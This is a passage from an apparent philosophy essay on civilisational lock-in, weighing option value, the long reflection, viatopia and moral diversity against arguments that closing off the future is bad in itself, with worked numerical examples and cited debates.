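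MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. Under one, every surviving civilisation is worth about 100, and under the other, its value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. For that person, there is about a 40% chance that a surviving civilisation will be worth between 10 and 90, so possible futures no longer fall neatly into two groups.

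This argument is weaker if much more is at stake under the theory that supports Dichotomy, because that theory might then deserve most of the weight in a decision. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories, with no natural stopping point. For example, a view on which the best uses of resources are a hundred thousand times better than the rest would outweigh one on which they are a thousand times better.

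They conclude that longtermists should work on all "grand challenges", which are events where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world-government decision would change it by about 4%. They also judge, without modelling it, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### Does the category add anything?

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, doubts that the wider category makes much practical difference. He agrees with MacAskill and Assadi that the strong form of Dichotomy is implausible, but finds a weaker version attractive. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as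 dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that will use it well and one that won't.

How much his objection matters depends on how common the exceptions are. Suppose nine in ten harmful lock-ins destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth destroys 5%. The milder kind then accounts for less than 1% of the expected harm, so someone who thought only about existential catastrophe would miss very little. If the proportions were reversed, it would account for about a third. Even rare or mild lock-ins could deserve attention if they were much easier to influence.

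People's views about value will affect which proportions they find plausible. Someone who thinks the best possible future is thousands of times better than a pleasant one should expect nearly any lock-in of ordinary human values to be a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a happy and free society is already close to ideal will expect many more lock-ins to do only limited damage. The strength of Cotton-Barratt's objection therefore depends on one's moral views. The idea of lock-in also remains useful in practice, because people who disagree about whether a world order would be catastrophic may still agree that it would be permanent.

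Cotton-Barratt also objects to describing Maxipok as false. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb "at best", and a rule of thumb can give bad advice in some cases and still be better than the alternatives. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests a stricter version, in which, for the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. It suggests that "near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the possible benefit and "close to near-best" 88%. Cotton-Barratt says that even when he broadly accepted Maxipok, he might not have agreed to anything so strong. He adds that the article proposes other things to work on without showing that people would do better by pursuing them than by following Maxipok.

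He is right that one imagined world government can't show how often the rule fails. But the example gives people reason to be wary of the rule when someone offers protection from extinction in return for permanent control.

### Is "risk" the right word?

If lock-in describes only structure, calling it a risk may seem contradictory, because people usually speak of the risk of something bad. Formation Research avoids the contradiction by distinguishing "lock-in" from "lock-in risk". It recognises positive, neutral and negative lock-ins, but uses "lock-in risk" only for the probability of negative ones, especially those that are harmful, oppressive, persistent and widespread. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly advises people to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur".

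This is consistent, but it again requires deciding what is bad. A religious believer and an atheist could agree that a state religion was locked in but disagree about whether it had ever been a lock-in risk. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions basic human rights as something people might want to make permanent, but people who disagree about which rights are basic will also disagree about which permanent rights are dangerous.

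Investors use "risk" more neutrally, to mean how widely the possible results are spread. Suppose a society adopts laws at random each century, with an even chance of good laws worth 100 or bad laws worth 60. Over a hundred centuries, the average will almost certainly be between 74 and 86. If the first century's laws become permanent, the average will be either 60 or 100. Lock-in therefore makes this society's future far riskier in the investor's sense, and one can see this without knowing which laws are good.

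But the expected value is 80 either way, so someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent. To prefer the open society, they would need a reason to think it would correct its mistakes more often than it abandoned what it had got right.

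## Lost options: why closing the future can be bad as a means

People usually expect an open society to correct its mistakes because its members can learn. If they may soon learn something relevant to a decision, they have a reason to postpone any choice they can't reverse. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much postponing such choices is worth when the decision is about forests or wild land. Longtermists have since applied the same reasoning to values and institutions.

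### Option value in economics

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but an old forest can't be brought back once it is destroyed. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value will make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about the average result. Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

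Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn more before making it. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to gather new information.

Suppose a government could dam an untouched valley. A dam built now would be worth 3 in the present and 10 in the future. Leaving the valley alone is worth nothing in the present, but researchers are about to find out whether a plant there yields a valuable medicine. There is a one in four chance that it does, which would make the preserved valley worth 30 in the future. Otherwise it would be worth nothing.

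A planner who looks only at averages will build the dam, because the preserved valley's expected future value is 7.5 and the dam's is 10. But a planner who waits for the researchers can keep the valley if the plant is useful and build the dam if it isn't. The expected value of waiting is ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 10 = 15, compared with 3 + 10 = 13 for building at once. Without the research, a planner who waited could expect only 10, so the option value is 15 − 10 = 5.

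In general, if *B*₀ is the future benefit of preserving the valley and *B*₁ the future benefit of developing it, then

option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where E means the expected value. It can't be negative, because someone who learns the facts first can always make the choice they would have made without them. But a positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the dam's present benefit were 8, building at once would be worth 18 and waiting would still be worth only 15.

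Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the idea to a partly hypothetical case in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a wild relative of corn grows in remote mountains. Breeders might use the plant to produce corn that grows back every year, unless someone develops the land first. In their example, development has expected future benefits of about $3.1 billion and preservation only about $0.8 billion. The option value is $328 million, so the owners should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than this amount.

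These models assume that people will learn the same things whether or not they act. That seems right for the wild corn, since breeders learn about it by studying it, not by clearing the land. The assumption is less clearly right for a way of life, which people may not understand until they have tried it. Fisher and Hanemann's proof also covers only all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

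Economists have also studied the preference for keeping options open without specifying what anyone will learn. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) examines people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later, as a diner chooses a restaurant before choosing a dish. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or chicken tomorrow, and would value the dish they want at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the two is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. A diner who already knew which dish they would want could choose a restaurant that serves only that dish and lose nothing.

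By this reasoning, losing an option does no harm if nobody would ever have a good reason to take it. If the restaurant removes a dish that the diner will certainly never want, the restaurant's value to the diner remains 10. The diner might still object because they value freedom of choice in itself, which *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* treats as a separate possible motive.

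### A worked example with values

Suppose the members of a world government must decide whether to make their favoured values permanent. They think there is a 60% chance these values are right. If they wait, there is a 90% chance that they or their successors will find the right ones, but also a chance *d* that a disaster destroys everything first. A future guided by the right values is worth 100, and any other future is worth nothing.

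Locking in the favoured values now has an expected value of 60. Waiting has an expected value of 90 × (1 − *d*), which is higher if *d* is below one third. The government should therefore accept quite a large risk to learn more.

This result assumes that the later deciders will act on what they learn. If they do so only 60% of the time, and everything is lost otherwise, the expected value of waiting falls to 54 × (1 − *d*), so waiting is worse even if it is perfectly safe. But deciders who ignore new evidence might adopt the values their predecessors favoured, which still have a 60% chance of being right. Then waiting is worth 78 × (1 − *d*) and is the better choice if *d* is below about 23%.

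| Assumptions | Lock in now | Wait | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later deciders always act on what they learn | 60 | 90 × (1 − *d*) | *d* is below 33% |
| They act on it 60% of the time, and otherwise all is lost | 60 | 54 × (1 − *d*) | Never |
| They act on it 60% of the time, and otherwise adopt the old favourites | 60 | 78 × (1 − *d*) | *d* is below 23% |
| They always act on it, and wrong values are still worth 80 | 92 | 98 × (1 − *d*) | *d* is below 6% |

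The last row shows why people who disagree about how bad a mistake would be will also disagree about how long to wait. Someone who thinks any decent society is nearly ideal has little to gain from further research into values and should take few risks for it.

The case for waiting therefore rests on four claims: that present values may be seriously wrong, that people will learn better ones, that those in power will act on what they learn, and that the wait will be safe enough.

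### Past moral mistakes

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that whole ages are as fallible as individuals, since every age has held opinions that later ones found false or even absurd. MacAskill makes a similar argument about morality, recorded in Aird's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He holds that people have always accepted as common sense things that now seem horrifying, and that we are very probably doing so too. Slavery is the usual example. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu criticise MacAskill on other points but agree that if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in, we would still have slavery and discrimination against women.

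Designers of ideal societies have a similar record. Forethought points out in its January 2026 essay on viatopia that many of the utopias proposed since Plato's *Republic* now look like dystopias, although their inventors were confident about them.

This is good evidence that some present values are mistaken, but weaker evidence that future people will do better. If values drifted at random, each generation would still disagree with its ancestors and think them wrong. To count the abolition of slavery as progress, we need a reason besides our present approval of it. One such reason is that defenders of slavery had to ignore or deny what enslaved people said about their own lives. Not every change in values has such a clear explanation.

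### The long reflection and viatopia

Several longtermists have proposed that humanity postpone its largest irreversible decisions until it has thought them through. *What is existential security* quotes the three phases of Ord's strategy: reach a state where existential risk is low and stays low, hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and then try to bring that future about.

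In 2018, MacAskill described the long reflection as a period in which ten billion people might spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* recounts that they would not settle other star systems or commit civilisation to one design during that time. MacAskill also wanted a variety of cultures, with fairly free migration between them. If many people left one society for another, that would be some evidence that the second was better to live in.

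Ord argues that there is no need to hurry, even if that means a delay of ten thousand years, because the expansion of the universe carries only a small share of galaxies permanently out of reach each year. In the example above, even a delay that lost 1% of all the resources within reach would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of finding the right values from 60% to 61%.

Viatopia is a broader idea, Forethought's term for any halfway state from which society can be expected to reach an outcome close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that outcome is. Forethought compares this to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. The essay contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which tries to design the final society in advance, and with Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which deals with the most urgent problems one at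 a time. Piecemeal reform avoids the arrogance of utopianism but gives little guidance on which problem to put first when people face many large ones at once.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. A viatopia would also need ways of steering towards better futures. People would have the means and motivation to reflect on their values, better arguments would tend to win, and a wide variety of futures would remain possible. Forethought adds that these arrangements should be hard to overturn, so a viatopia might have to fix some rules in place to keep other possibilities open.

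A weakness of the comparison with primary goods is that wealth, knowledge and technology are useful for almost any purpose, including a tyrant's. They help whoever holds power get what they want, which is good only if they want the right things. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the conditions for good steering, which are harder to agree on and to build.

Nobody has shown how to persuade governments to wait for centuries, but they might agree to wait for a month. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the country leading in AI could pause development for a month and use the time to think about whether to extend the pause. A global constitutional convention could similarly adopt a constitution for one year and then negotiate again. Both proposals are a benign version of the way some rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one.

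Such a pause could also lapse at any renewal. If each monthly renewal had a 90% chance of success, a one-month pause would have only about a 31% chance of lasting a year. The proposal works much better if a little reflection convinces people that they need more, which is the hope expressed in the essay.

### Would more time make people wiser?

*The long reflection as the great stagnation* objects that a long standstill could make people worse at thinking. People who misunderstand the world tend to lose in war and commerce, and engineers succeed by reasoning carefully. Without such tests, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or because they help a group claim resources. If the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do it. The essay cites Japan, which it says produced no great advance during its isolation.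 It recommends that people reflect while the economy keeps growing and they settle other galaxies.

The objection targets one version of the long reflection, in which economic growth stops, and the essay admits that MacAskill may not have intended this. People could ban interstellar settlement and still trade, build machines and do science. Winning a war is also poor evidence that the winner's values are right. If the first division of space is permanent, settling it during the reflection would close some of the most important options before anyone had finished thinking. But the essay is right that waiting changes the people who wait. If waiting made them less likely to find the right values, even a completely safe delay would be a mistake.

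In July 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a different doubt. Dai thinks people have deeper flaws than the lack of time to think that the term "long reflection" suggests: they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, they treat morality largely as a contest for status, and flattery or a clever argument can easily mislead them. AI systems that sincerely tried to help would not necessarily fix this. Dai proposes a "Long Self-Correction" instead, in which people try to repair these flaws before they build very powerful technologies, and nobody gains the power to end the process permanently. Dai hopes this could work because humans have somehow made progress on such problems over a very long time and may continue to do so.

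Waiting can still be worthwhile despite human flaws, because those flaws also make it less likely that present values are right. Suppose the favoured values have only a 20% chance of being right, and waiting would raise this to 30%. Waiting is still better if the chance of disaster is below one third, the same threshold as with 60% and 90%. Dai's objection is stronger against plans with a fixed end date, because people who overestimate their own wisdom may decide after a few years that they have finished and lock in their conclusions.

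The length of the wait also depends on what people need to do during it. Torges reports that some thinkers now expect AI-aided reflection to take only weeks or months. He distinguishes learning facts, which AI could speed up enormously, from coming to value different things, which takes experience and practice over roughly a human lifetime.

The process could therefore finish within months only if people handed most of it to machines. In his Forethought essay, Torges warns that our wiser future selves might seem extremely alien to us. If we gave them control at once, we would have to live in their world with the values we have now. This makes the 90% in the worked example harder to interpret, because the values that people would accept after ten thousand years of experience may not be the right ones to impose on people who haven't had that experience.

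### Moral diversity among the powerful

People may also learn more if those in power disagree with one another. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) uses models to estimate how many people should share power if the only aim is to reach a near-best future. The estimates range from 10,000 to a million, provided these people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do.

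Some of the benefit of sharing power comes from better reflection. A sole ruler's advisers may depend on the ruler and be afraid to argue. According to the essay, most of the gain from having equals who disagree would probably come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. With more powerholders, someone is more likely to defend a rare moral view that contains an important insight, or to search many such views for insights. This benefit might continue up to about 10,000 people.

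Diversity also makes moral trade possible, in which people with different values exchange things that matter more to one side than to the other. The essay imagines that most powerful people care mainly about nearby space, so they would trade away distant galaxies for little in return. A few "bodhisattvas" want to use those galaxies in the best way, and an equally small number of "rivals" want to use them for something incompatible. The two groups divide the distant galaxies according to their numbers.

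If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the bodhisattvas' expected share of the galaxies is ½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ), where *N* is the number of powerholders. The share is about 1% with 100 powerholders, because there is probably nobody of either type among them. It rises to about 9% with 1,000 and about 43% with 10,000, then levels off near 50%, because additional people are as likely to be rivals as bodhisattvas.

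A larger group can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared project at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own projects. Nobody would contribute alone. But if 2,000 people agree to contribute a dollar each, every person gives up one dollar and gets a benefit worth two.

The costs of diversity include conflict, failures of coordination and the danger that someone wants to destroy everything. If one person in 100,000 were such a "destroyer", a group of 10,000 powerholders would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of a million almost certainly would. When destroyers are added to the essay's model, including more than about 10,000 people brings no further benefit. According to the essay, though, it is fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

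According to the essay, its results are very sensitive to guesses about how common these types are. The essay also leaves out fairness, and it suggests that the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the models indicate. A small group that seized power together would probably share a background and outlook, so a hundred conspirators might provide little more diversity than one. The models therefore give better support for preventing a takeover by a small group than for any exact number of powerholders.

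These arguments also support diversity more directly than they support an open future. If a million people held permanent and equal shares of power, they could still trade with one another and pay for shared projects. Only the benefits to reflection require their values to remain open to change. Some people make the separate claim that a variety of values is good apart from these benefits.

### Who inherits the options

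People sometimes use option value to argue that preventing extinction must be good even if we don't know whether the future will be. They argue that our descendants will know more than we do and can avoid any kind of future they discover would be terrible. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks this gives far too much weight to option value. The same doubt applies to keeping values and institutions open, because whoever is in power later will decide what to do with the options.

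Suppose there is an 80% chance that our successors will be wise and a 20% chance that they will be cruel, and that either group could settle the galaxy or leave it empty. Wise successors would create a future worth 100 by settling it, but would leave it empty if they discovered that settlement would do harm. Cruel successors would settle it regardless, creating a future worth −500. The option to leave the galaxy empty wouldn't prevent that loss, because the cruel successors would never use it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* similarly argues that the option value of preventing extinction is small, because most of the expected harm in the future plausibly comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could make now.

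This is a serious objection to any argument that treats "humanity" as one person who grows wiser with age. But the present deciders might be the cruel ones, so it doesn't follow that people should lock things in now. Citizens ruled by a tyrant would have good reason to keep the constitution open to change until someone better took over. An option's value depends on how the people who will inherit it compare with those who would otherwise decide today.

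MacAskill argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake, and he infers that the best futures are much more likely than the worst. Persson and Savulescu accept the difference in motives but reject the inference, because harming people is much easier than helping them. Almost anyone with a car could kill or injure many people by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many alone. Living bodies and ecosystems work well only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People who care mostly about themselves and those close to them may therefore do enormous harm as a side effect or by mistake.

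Vaccines are a partial exception, since they have saved hundreds of millions of lives. But a great many people had to cooperate to produce and distribute them, while one person might be able to release a dangerous pathogen.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that concern for distant generations will ever become a leading ideal worldwide, because people find it hard to care about strangers they will never meet. They think humans need moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make them less partial. If they are right, waiting is more dangerous than it looks, and people who decide later are less likely to act on what they learn. But people this partial would also lock in partial values if they acted today. Their argument supports waiting if people can realistically be made less partial, and otherwise weakens the case for it.

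### The danger of waiting

Ord puts safety before the long reflection because even a small risk adds up over a long period. In the worked example, waiting was better as long as the total chance of disaster stayed below one third. At a risk of 1% a year, the total would reach one third in about 40 years, and at 0.1% a year, in about 400. For a reflection of 10,000 years, the annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 25,000. The risk from natural disasters alone is probably well below that limit, since Ord estimates it at 1 in 10,000 per century. It is much less certain whether people could reduce the risks from their own weapons and technology that far.

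Some options may also disappear while people are still thinking. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* quotes Hanson's argument that many small, correlated choices often add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

The long reflection doesn't require people to prevent every irreversible change. The world could permanently lose a language or a style of music and still be able to choose a good future, although those losses might matter for other reasons. But somebody would have to decide which changes were too important to allow, and would need enough power to stop them, and that authority might itself become a lock-in.

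The strength of the case for waiting also depends on what a government proposes to make permanent. If people are 99% sure that slavery is wrong, and a thousand years of debate would make them 99.5% sure, waiting to ban it permanently is worthwhile only if the delay carries less than about a 0.5% chance of disaster. They could reasonably accept a much larger risk from delaying the lock-in of a complete theory of what makes life good, because they may well be wrong about it now. Option value therefore makes lock-in bad only under certain conditions, which might hold for some clauses of a constitution and not others.

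## Whether closing the future is bad in itself

Option value gives people a reason to keep an option only if they might later want to use it. Someone who thinks lock-in is bad in itself must also regret the loss of futures that nobody would have chosen.

### Two worlds with one history

Imagine two worlds, Open and Closed. In each, people adopt a constitution that guarantees freedom of religion and keep it for 500 million years. The same people live in both worlds, do the same things and are equally happy. Each world also has an army of machines in bunkers. In Open, the machines have orders to let people repeal the constitution whenever they like. In Closed, they have orders to stop anyone who tries. Nobody in either world ever tries to repeal it, so the machines never act. Is Closed worse than Open?

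If people in Closed knew about the orders, some might feel trapped and be less happy. If they falsely believed they could change the constitution, a critic might really be objecting to the deception. So suppose nobody in either world has ever wondered what the machines would do. Suppose also that the constitution was certain to work well, because otherwise Closed would have taken a gamble that Open avoided.

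G. E. Moore used a similar test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and asked whether it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who says yes must think beauty has value besides the pleasure it gives. Likewise, someone who thinks Closed is worse can't be objecting to unhappiness or uncorrected mistakes, because Closed has no more of either than Open.

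Tests like this are easy to misread. People have good reason to distrust anyone who uses an army to enforce a law, and they may still feel that distrust in a case that gives no grounds for it. The test also doesn't measure how much worse Closed is. If openness adds 1 to a year otherwise worth 100, locking in a law that makes every year better by 2 is still an improvement.

Even if we judge the two worlds equally good, openness could still matter in itself in other cases. Moore thought that the value of a whole could differ from the total value of its parts, so openness might have no value for people who never think about their alternatives but considerable value for people who consider and reject them. We can test this with a second version of the case, in which every generation in both worlds debates the constitution and votes to keep it, but the machines in Closed would have ignored any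 other result.

### Freedom as something good in itself

One argument that Closed is worse has two premises:

1. Having more freedom is good apart from the value of the particular things one is free to do.
2. People who can't change their constitution have less freedom than people who can, even if they never want to change it.

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends the first premise in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), an interview about his work. The freedom to worship, for example, is valuable partly because worship matters to people. Carter thinks that a set of freedoms also has "non-specific" value, which depends only on how much freedom the set contains. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka had argued that once we know how valuable each particular liberty is, describing how free someone is overall adds nothing. Carter agrees that this follows if we measure freedom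 by the value of people's options. He concludes that we should measure it another way, such as by the physical extent of the actions open to a person.

An opposing paper, *The importance of liberty is not in its value*, argues that freedom makes it possible for actions to have value but adds none of its own. For example, a gift is generous only if the giver could have kept it, but we needn't count the giver's freedom as a good in addition to the generosity. On this view, Closed is worse than Open only if something valuable that people do in Open depends on their power to repeal the constitution.

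The second premise depends on what freedom is. *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) sets out a scheme by the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini that sorts theories of freedom by two questions. Does freedom require only that nobody interferes with you, or also that nobody would interfere if things had gone differently? And does all interference count, or only interference that is arbitrary or unjust? If only actual interference matters, people in the two worlds are equally free, because the machines never leave their bunkers. If possible interference matters too, but only when it is unjust, a defender of Closed could reply that protecting religious freedom is not unjust. Closed is less free whatever its constitution contains only if every kind of interference counts, including interference that never happens.

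#### Fasting and starving

In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen gave a reason to care about options that people reject. He observed that a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who could have eaten is fasting. Sen suggested that we describe what people do partly by what else they could have done. On this view, taking away the options a person rejects changes what they achieve by choosing, even if they still choose the same thing.

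In the same way, one might say that people in Open uphold religious freedom, while people in Closed merely have it. This is most convincing in the version with votes, since people who never think about the constitution do little to uphold it in either world. But even there the comparison with fasting is imperfect. Suppose a man resolves not to eat, unaware that he has no food. He shows as much self-control as he would if he had some, although he gives up less than he thinks. Similarly, voters in Closed weigh the arguments and make up their minds in the same way as voters in Open, but a different decision would have no effect.

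#### Does freedom depend on the number of options?

If freedom is good as such, we need some way to tell which of two societies has more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible conditions leave only one way to do so. They apply to any collection of options, which could be different forms of government:

- Any two collections with only one option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
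- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two collections, or removing one they share, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

Suppose one society can only be a democracy and another can only be a theocracy. By the first condition, they are equally free. They remain equally free if we add monarchy to both, so a choice between democracy and monarchy offers as much freedom as a choice between theocracy and monarchy. Similarly, a society that can only be a monarchy is as free as one that can only be an oligarchy, and adding theocracy to both shows that a choice between monarchy and theocracy offers as much freedom as a choice between oligarchy and theocracy. A choice between democracy and monarchy therefore offers as much freedom as a choice between oligarchy and theocracy. The same steps work for larger sets of options, so only the number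 of options matters, and a people who could choose among three kinds of tyranny would be freer than a people who could choose between two kinds of democracy.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves describe this counting principle as naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the condition that all single options are equal. Keeping that condition and weakening the other two leaves only rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of ten, a lock-in that reduced a thousand possible futures to ten would leave freedom unchanged. Foster thinks the condition makes sense only when we know nothing about the options except how many there are.

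Sen objects that the quality of options matters. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of a buyer who is offered a second car just like the first except for a defective gearbox. The buyer has one more option but can't do any better than before. If every constitution that the machines in Closed would have blocked were plainly worse than the existing one, people there would have lost only options like the defective car. By Sen's standard, the loss would be serious only if reasonable people might have preferred some of the blocked constitutions.

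Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, offers another way to resist the theorem, arguing that a person can have freedom without having freedom of choice. Someone with a single option has no choice but is still free to do that one thing, and one such person could be freer than another. This is a reason to accept the first condition for choice but reject it for freedom.

#### Gustafsson's paradox

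Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice can't be valuable in itself, because the conditions such a value ought to meet contradict one another. In his main example, sensible people might either buy insurance or go without it, but all of them would prefer to get it free. The contradiction arises in four steps:

1. If freedom of choice is good in itself, a choice between buying insurance and going without offers more of this good than being forced to buy it.
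2. Adding free insurance to those two options can't make the choice less valuable. Having all three options therefore also offers more of the good than being forced to buy.
3. No sensible person would buy insurance or go without it if they could have it free. Having all three options therefore offers no more of the good than being forced to take the free insurance.
4. It follows that being forced to take free insurance offers more freedom of choice, in value, than being forced to buy it. But neither offers any choice at all.

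The same contradiction arises for constitutions. Suppose reasonable people might disagree about two decent constitutions, and a third is clearly better than both. The first two take the place of buying insurance and going without it, and the third takes the place of free insurance.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who had proved a similar theorem, think the conditions seem plausible because we shift between two ideas: the value of being able to satisfy several reasonable preferences and the value of making significant choices. Gustafsson replies that if both are valuable, the contradiction returns when we combine them into one overall value.

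A defender of freedom can instead reject the third step, as Thomas Hurka does. He holds that even clearly worse options make a choice more valuable. Carter's view also supports this, since he measures freedom without regard to how good the options are. Rejecting the step avoids the paradox, but it means that a society gains something good in itself from being able to become a tyranny no sensible person would want. Some people will accept that, because they admire those who could oppress their neighbours but don't. Anyone who finds it absurd should doubt that freedom of choice is good in itself, or at least that it always is.

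#### Whose freedom?

Even if freedom is good in itself, each person in Closed may have almost as much of it as each person in Open. In a society of eight billion voters, almost nobody could change the constitution alone, so the machines take very little freedom from each person. They may even protect individual freedom, since 51% of voters could impose compulsory worship on the other 49% in Open but not in Closed.

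A group's power to govern itself is a different good from the freedom of its members. Anyone who argues that lock-in is bad because people lose something as a group therefore needs to defend the value of that power separately.

### The claim of each generation to rule itself

Thomas Jefferson gave the classic defence in a letter to James Madison from Paris in September 1789. Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another and answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces without owning it or using it up. From mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, he proposed that people rewrite their laws and constitutions that often and take on no debt they couldn't repay in the same period. Sloan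 (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that the main idea was already common. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that the living owe a debt to the dead for the improvements the dead made.

Jefferson also considered the reply that a generation is free as long as it can repeal the laws it inherits. He rejected it because repeal is difficult in practice, since factions get control of assemblies and private interests lead representatives astray. Thomas Paine instead held in *Rights of Man* (1791) that an old law remains in force because the living have not repealed it, and that this counts as consent, provided they are able to repeal it. Edmund Burke had appealed to a declaration in which Parliament, a century earlier, bound the English and their descendants to the monarchy for ever. Paine called this "the vanity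 and presumption of governing beyond the grave".

Jefferson would object to both worlds, because neither constitution expires. Paine would accept Open, where people consent to the constitution by leaving it alone, and object to Closed, where leaving it alone doesn't show consent. The founders of Closed chose their own constitution and denied that right to 20 million later generations, assuming a generation lasts 25 years. Paine objects to this inequality, so his objection applies even if the founders chose well.

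#### Domination by the dead

Some recent philosophers see the complaint as one about domination. In republican political thought, one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even without using it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report that several republicans think earlier generations dominate later ones in this way. They also report Ludvig Beckman's reply that present governments can't rule future people, because future people can repeal or change the laws. Future people can do this in Open but not in Closed, so his reply works only where there is no lock-in.

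Republicans also face a difficulty. The founders of Open could have given their machines the same orders as the founders of Closed. If unused power is enough for domination, they dominated their descendants too. Carter objects more generally that some republican theories imply that virtually everyone everywhere is completely unfree. A republican could answer that the important difference is in the machines, which would yield to a vote in Open but in Closed hold power over every living generation without being accountable to any of them.

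#### People who would not otherwise exist

Real lock-ins, unlike the one in Closed, would change history. They would affect who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few generations an entirely different set of people would exist. This creates the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman born a thousand years after a lock-in has a good life but complains that she can't change her country's constitution. Without the lock-in she would never have been born, so it is hard to see how the lock-in has made her worse off.

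Schmidt and Barrett mention two common responses. Many philosophers think it is wrong to bring people into existence if their rights will be violated, even if their lives are worth living. Others think we can have duties to future people whoever they turn out to be, much as a mayor has duties to next year's residents without knowing their names. Either response lets the woman say the founders wronged her without having to show they made her worse off. But the appeal to rights works only if people have a right to change their constitution, which is the point in dispute. The two worlds contain the same people, so anyone who thinks the later generations in Closed are wronged can't be making a mistake about identity.

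#### People designed to approve

The case is harder if the founders shape their descendants instead of relying on an army. C. S. Lewis foresaw this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is often the power of earlier generations over later ones. If one age could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be subject to that power. They might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided how they would use them.

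Suppose the founders of a third world design descendants who will always love the constitution and who are legally free to repeal it. By Paine's test, the descendants consent. Foster describes three ways to corrupt a choice, using the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Society might close other occupations to her, pressure might distort her preferences, or an official might choose for her. In each case, we may think worse of the result even if she would have chosen the same job freely. The machines in Closed resemble the first kind of interference, and designed descendants resemble the second. A seller who drugs a customer so that she wants a car can't defend the sale by saying that she wanted it, and the founders' appeal to consent seems just as weak.

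But nobody chooses their first values, and every parent tries to pass some on. Lewis answered that traditional teachers hold themselves to the values they teach, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly, while the people he feared are like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds don't share. This distinction doesn't settle the matter, since the founders might sincerely love their constitution and live by it. Asking whether the descendants could change their minds if they came across a good reason to seems more promising. But founders could leave their descendants open-minded about everything except the constitution, and most parents try to make a few convictions, such as a horror of cruelty, just as firm.

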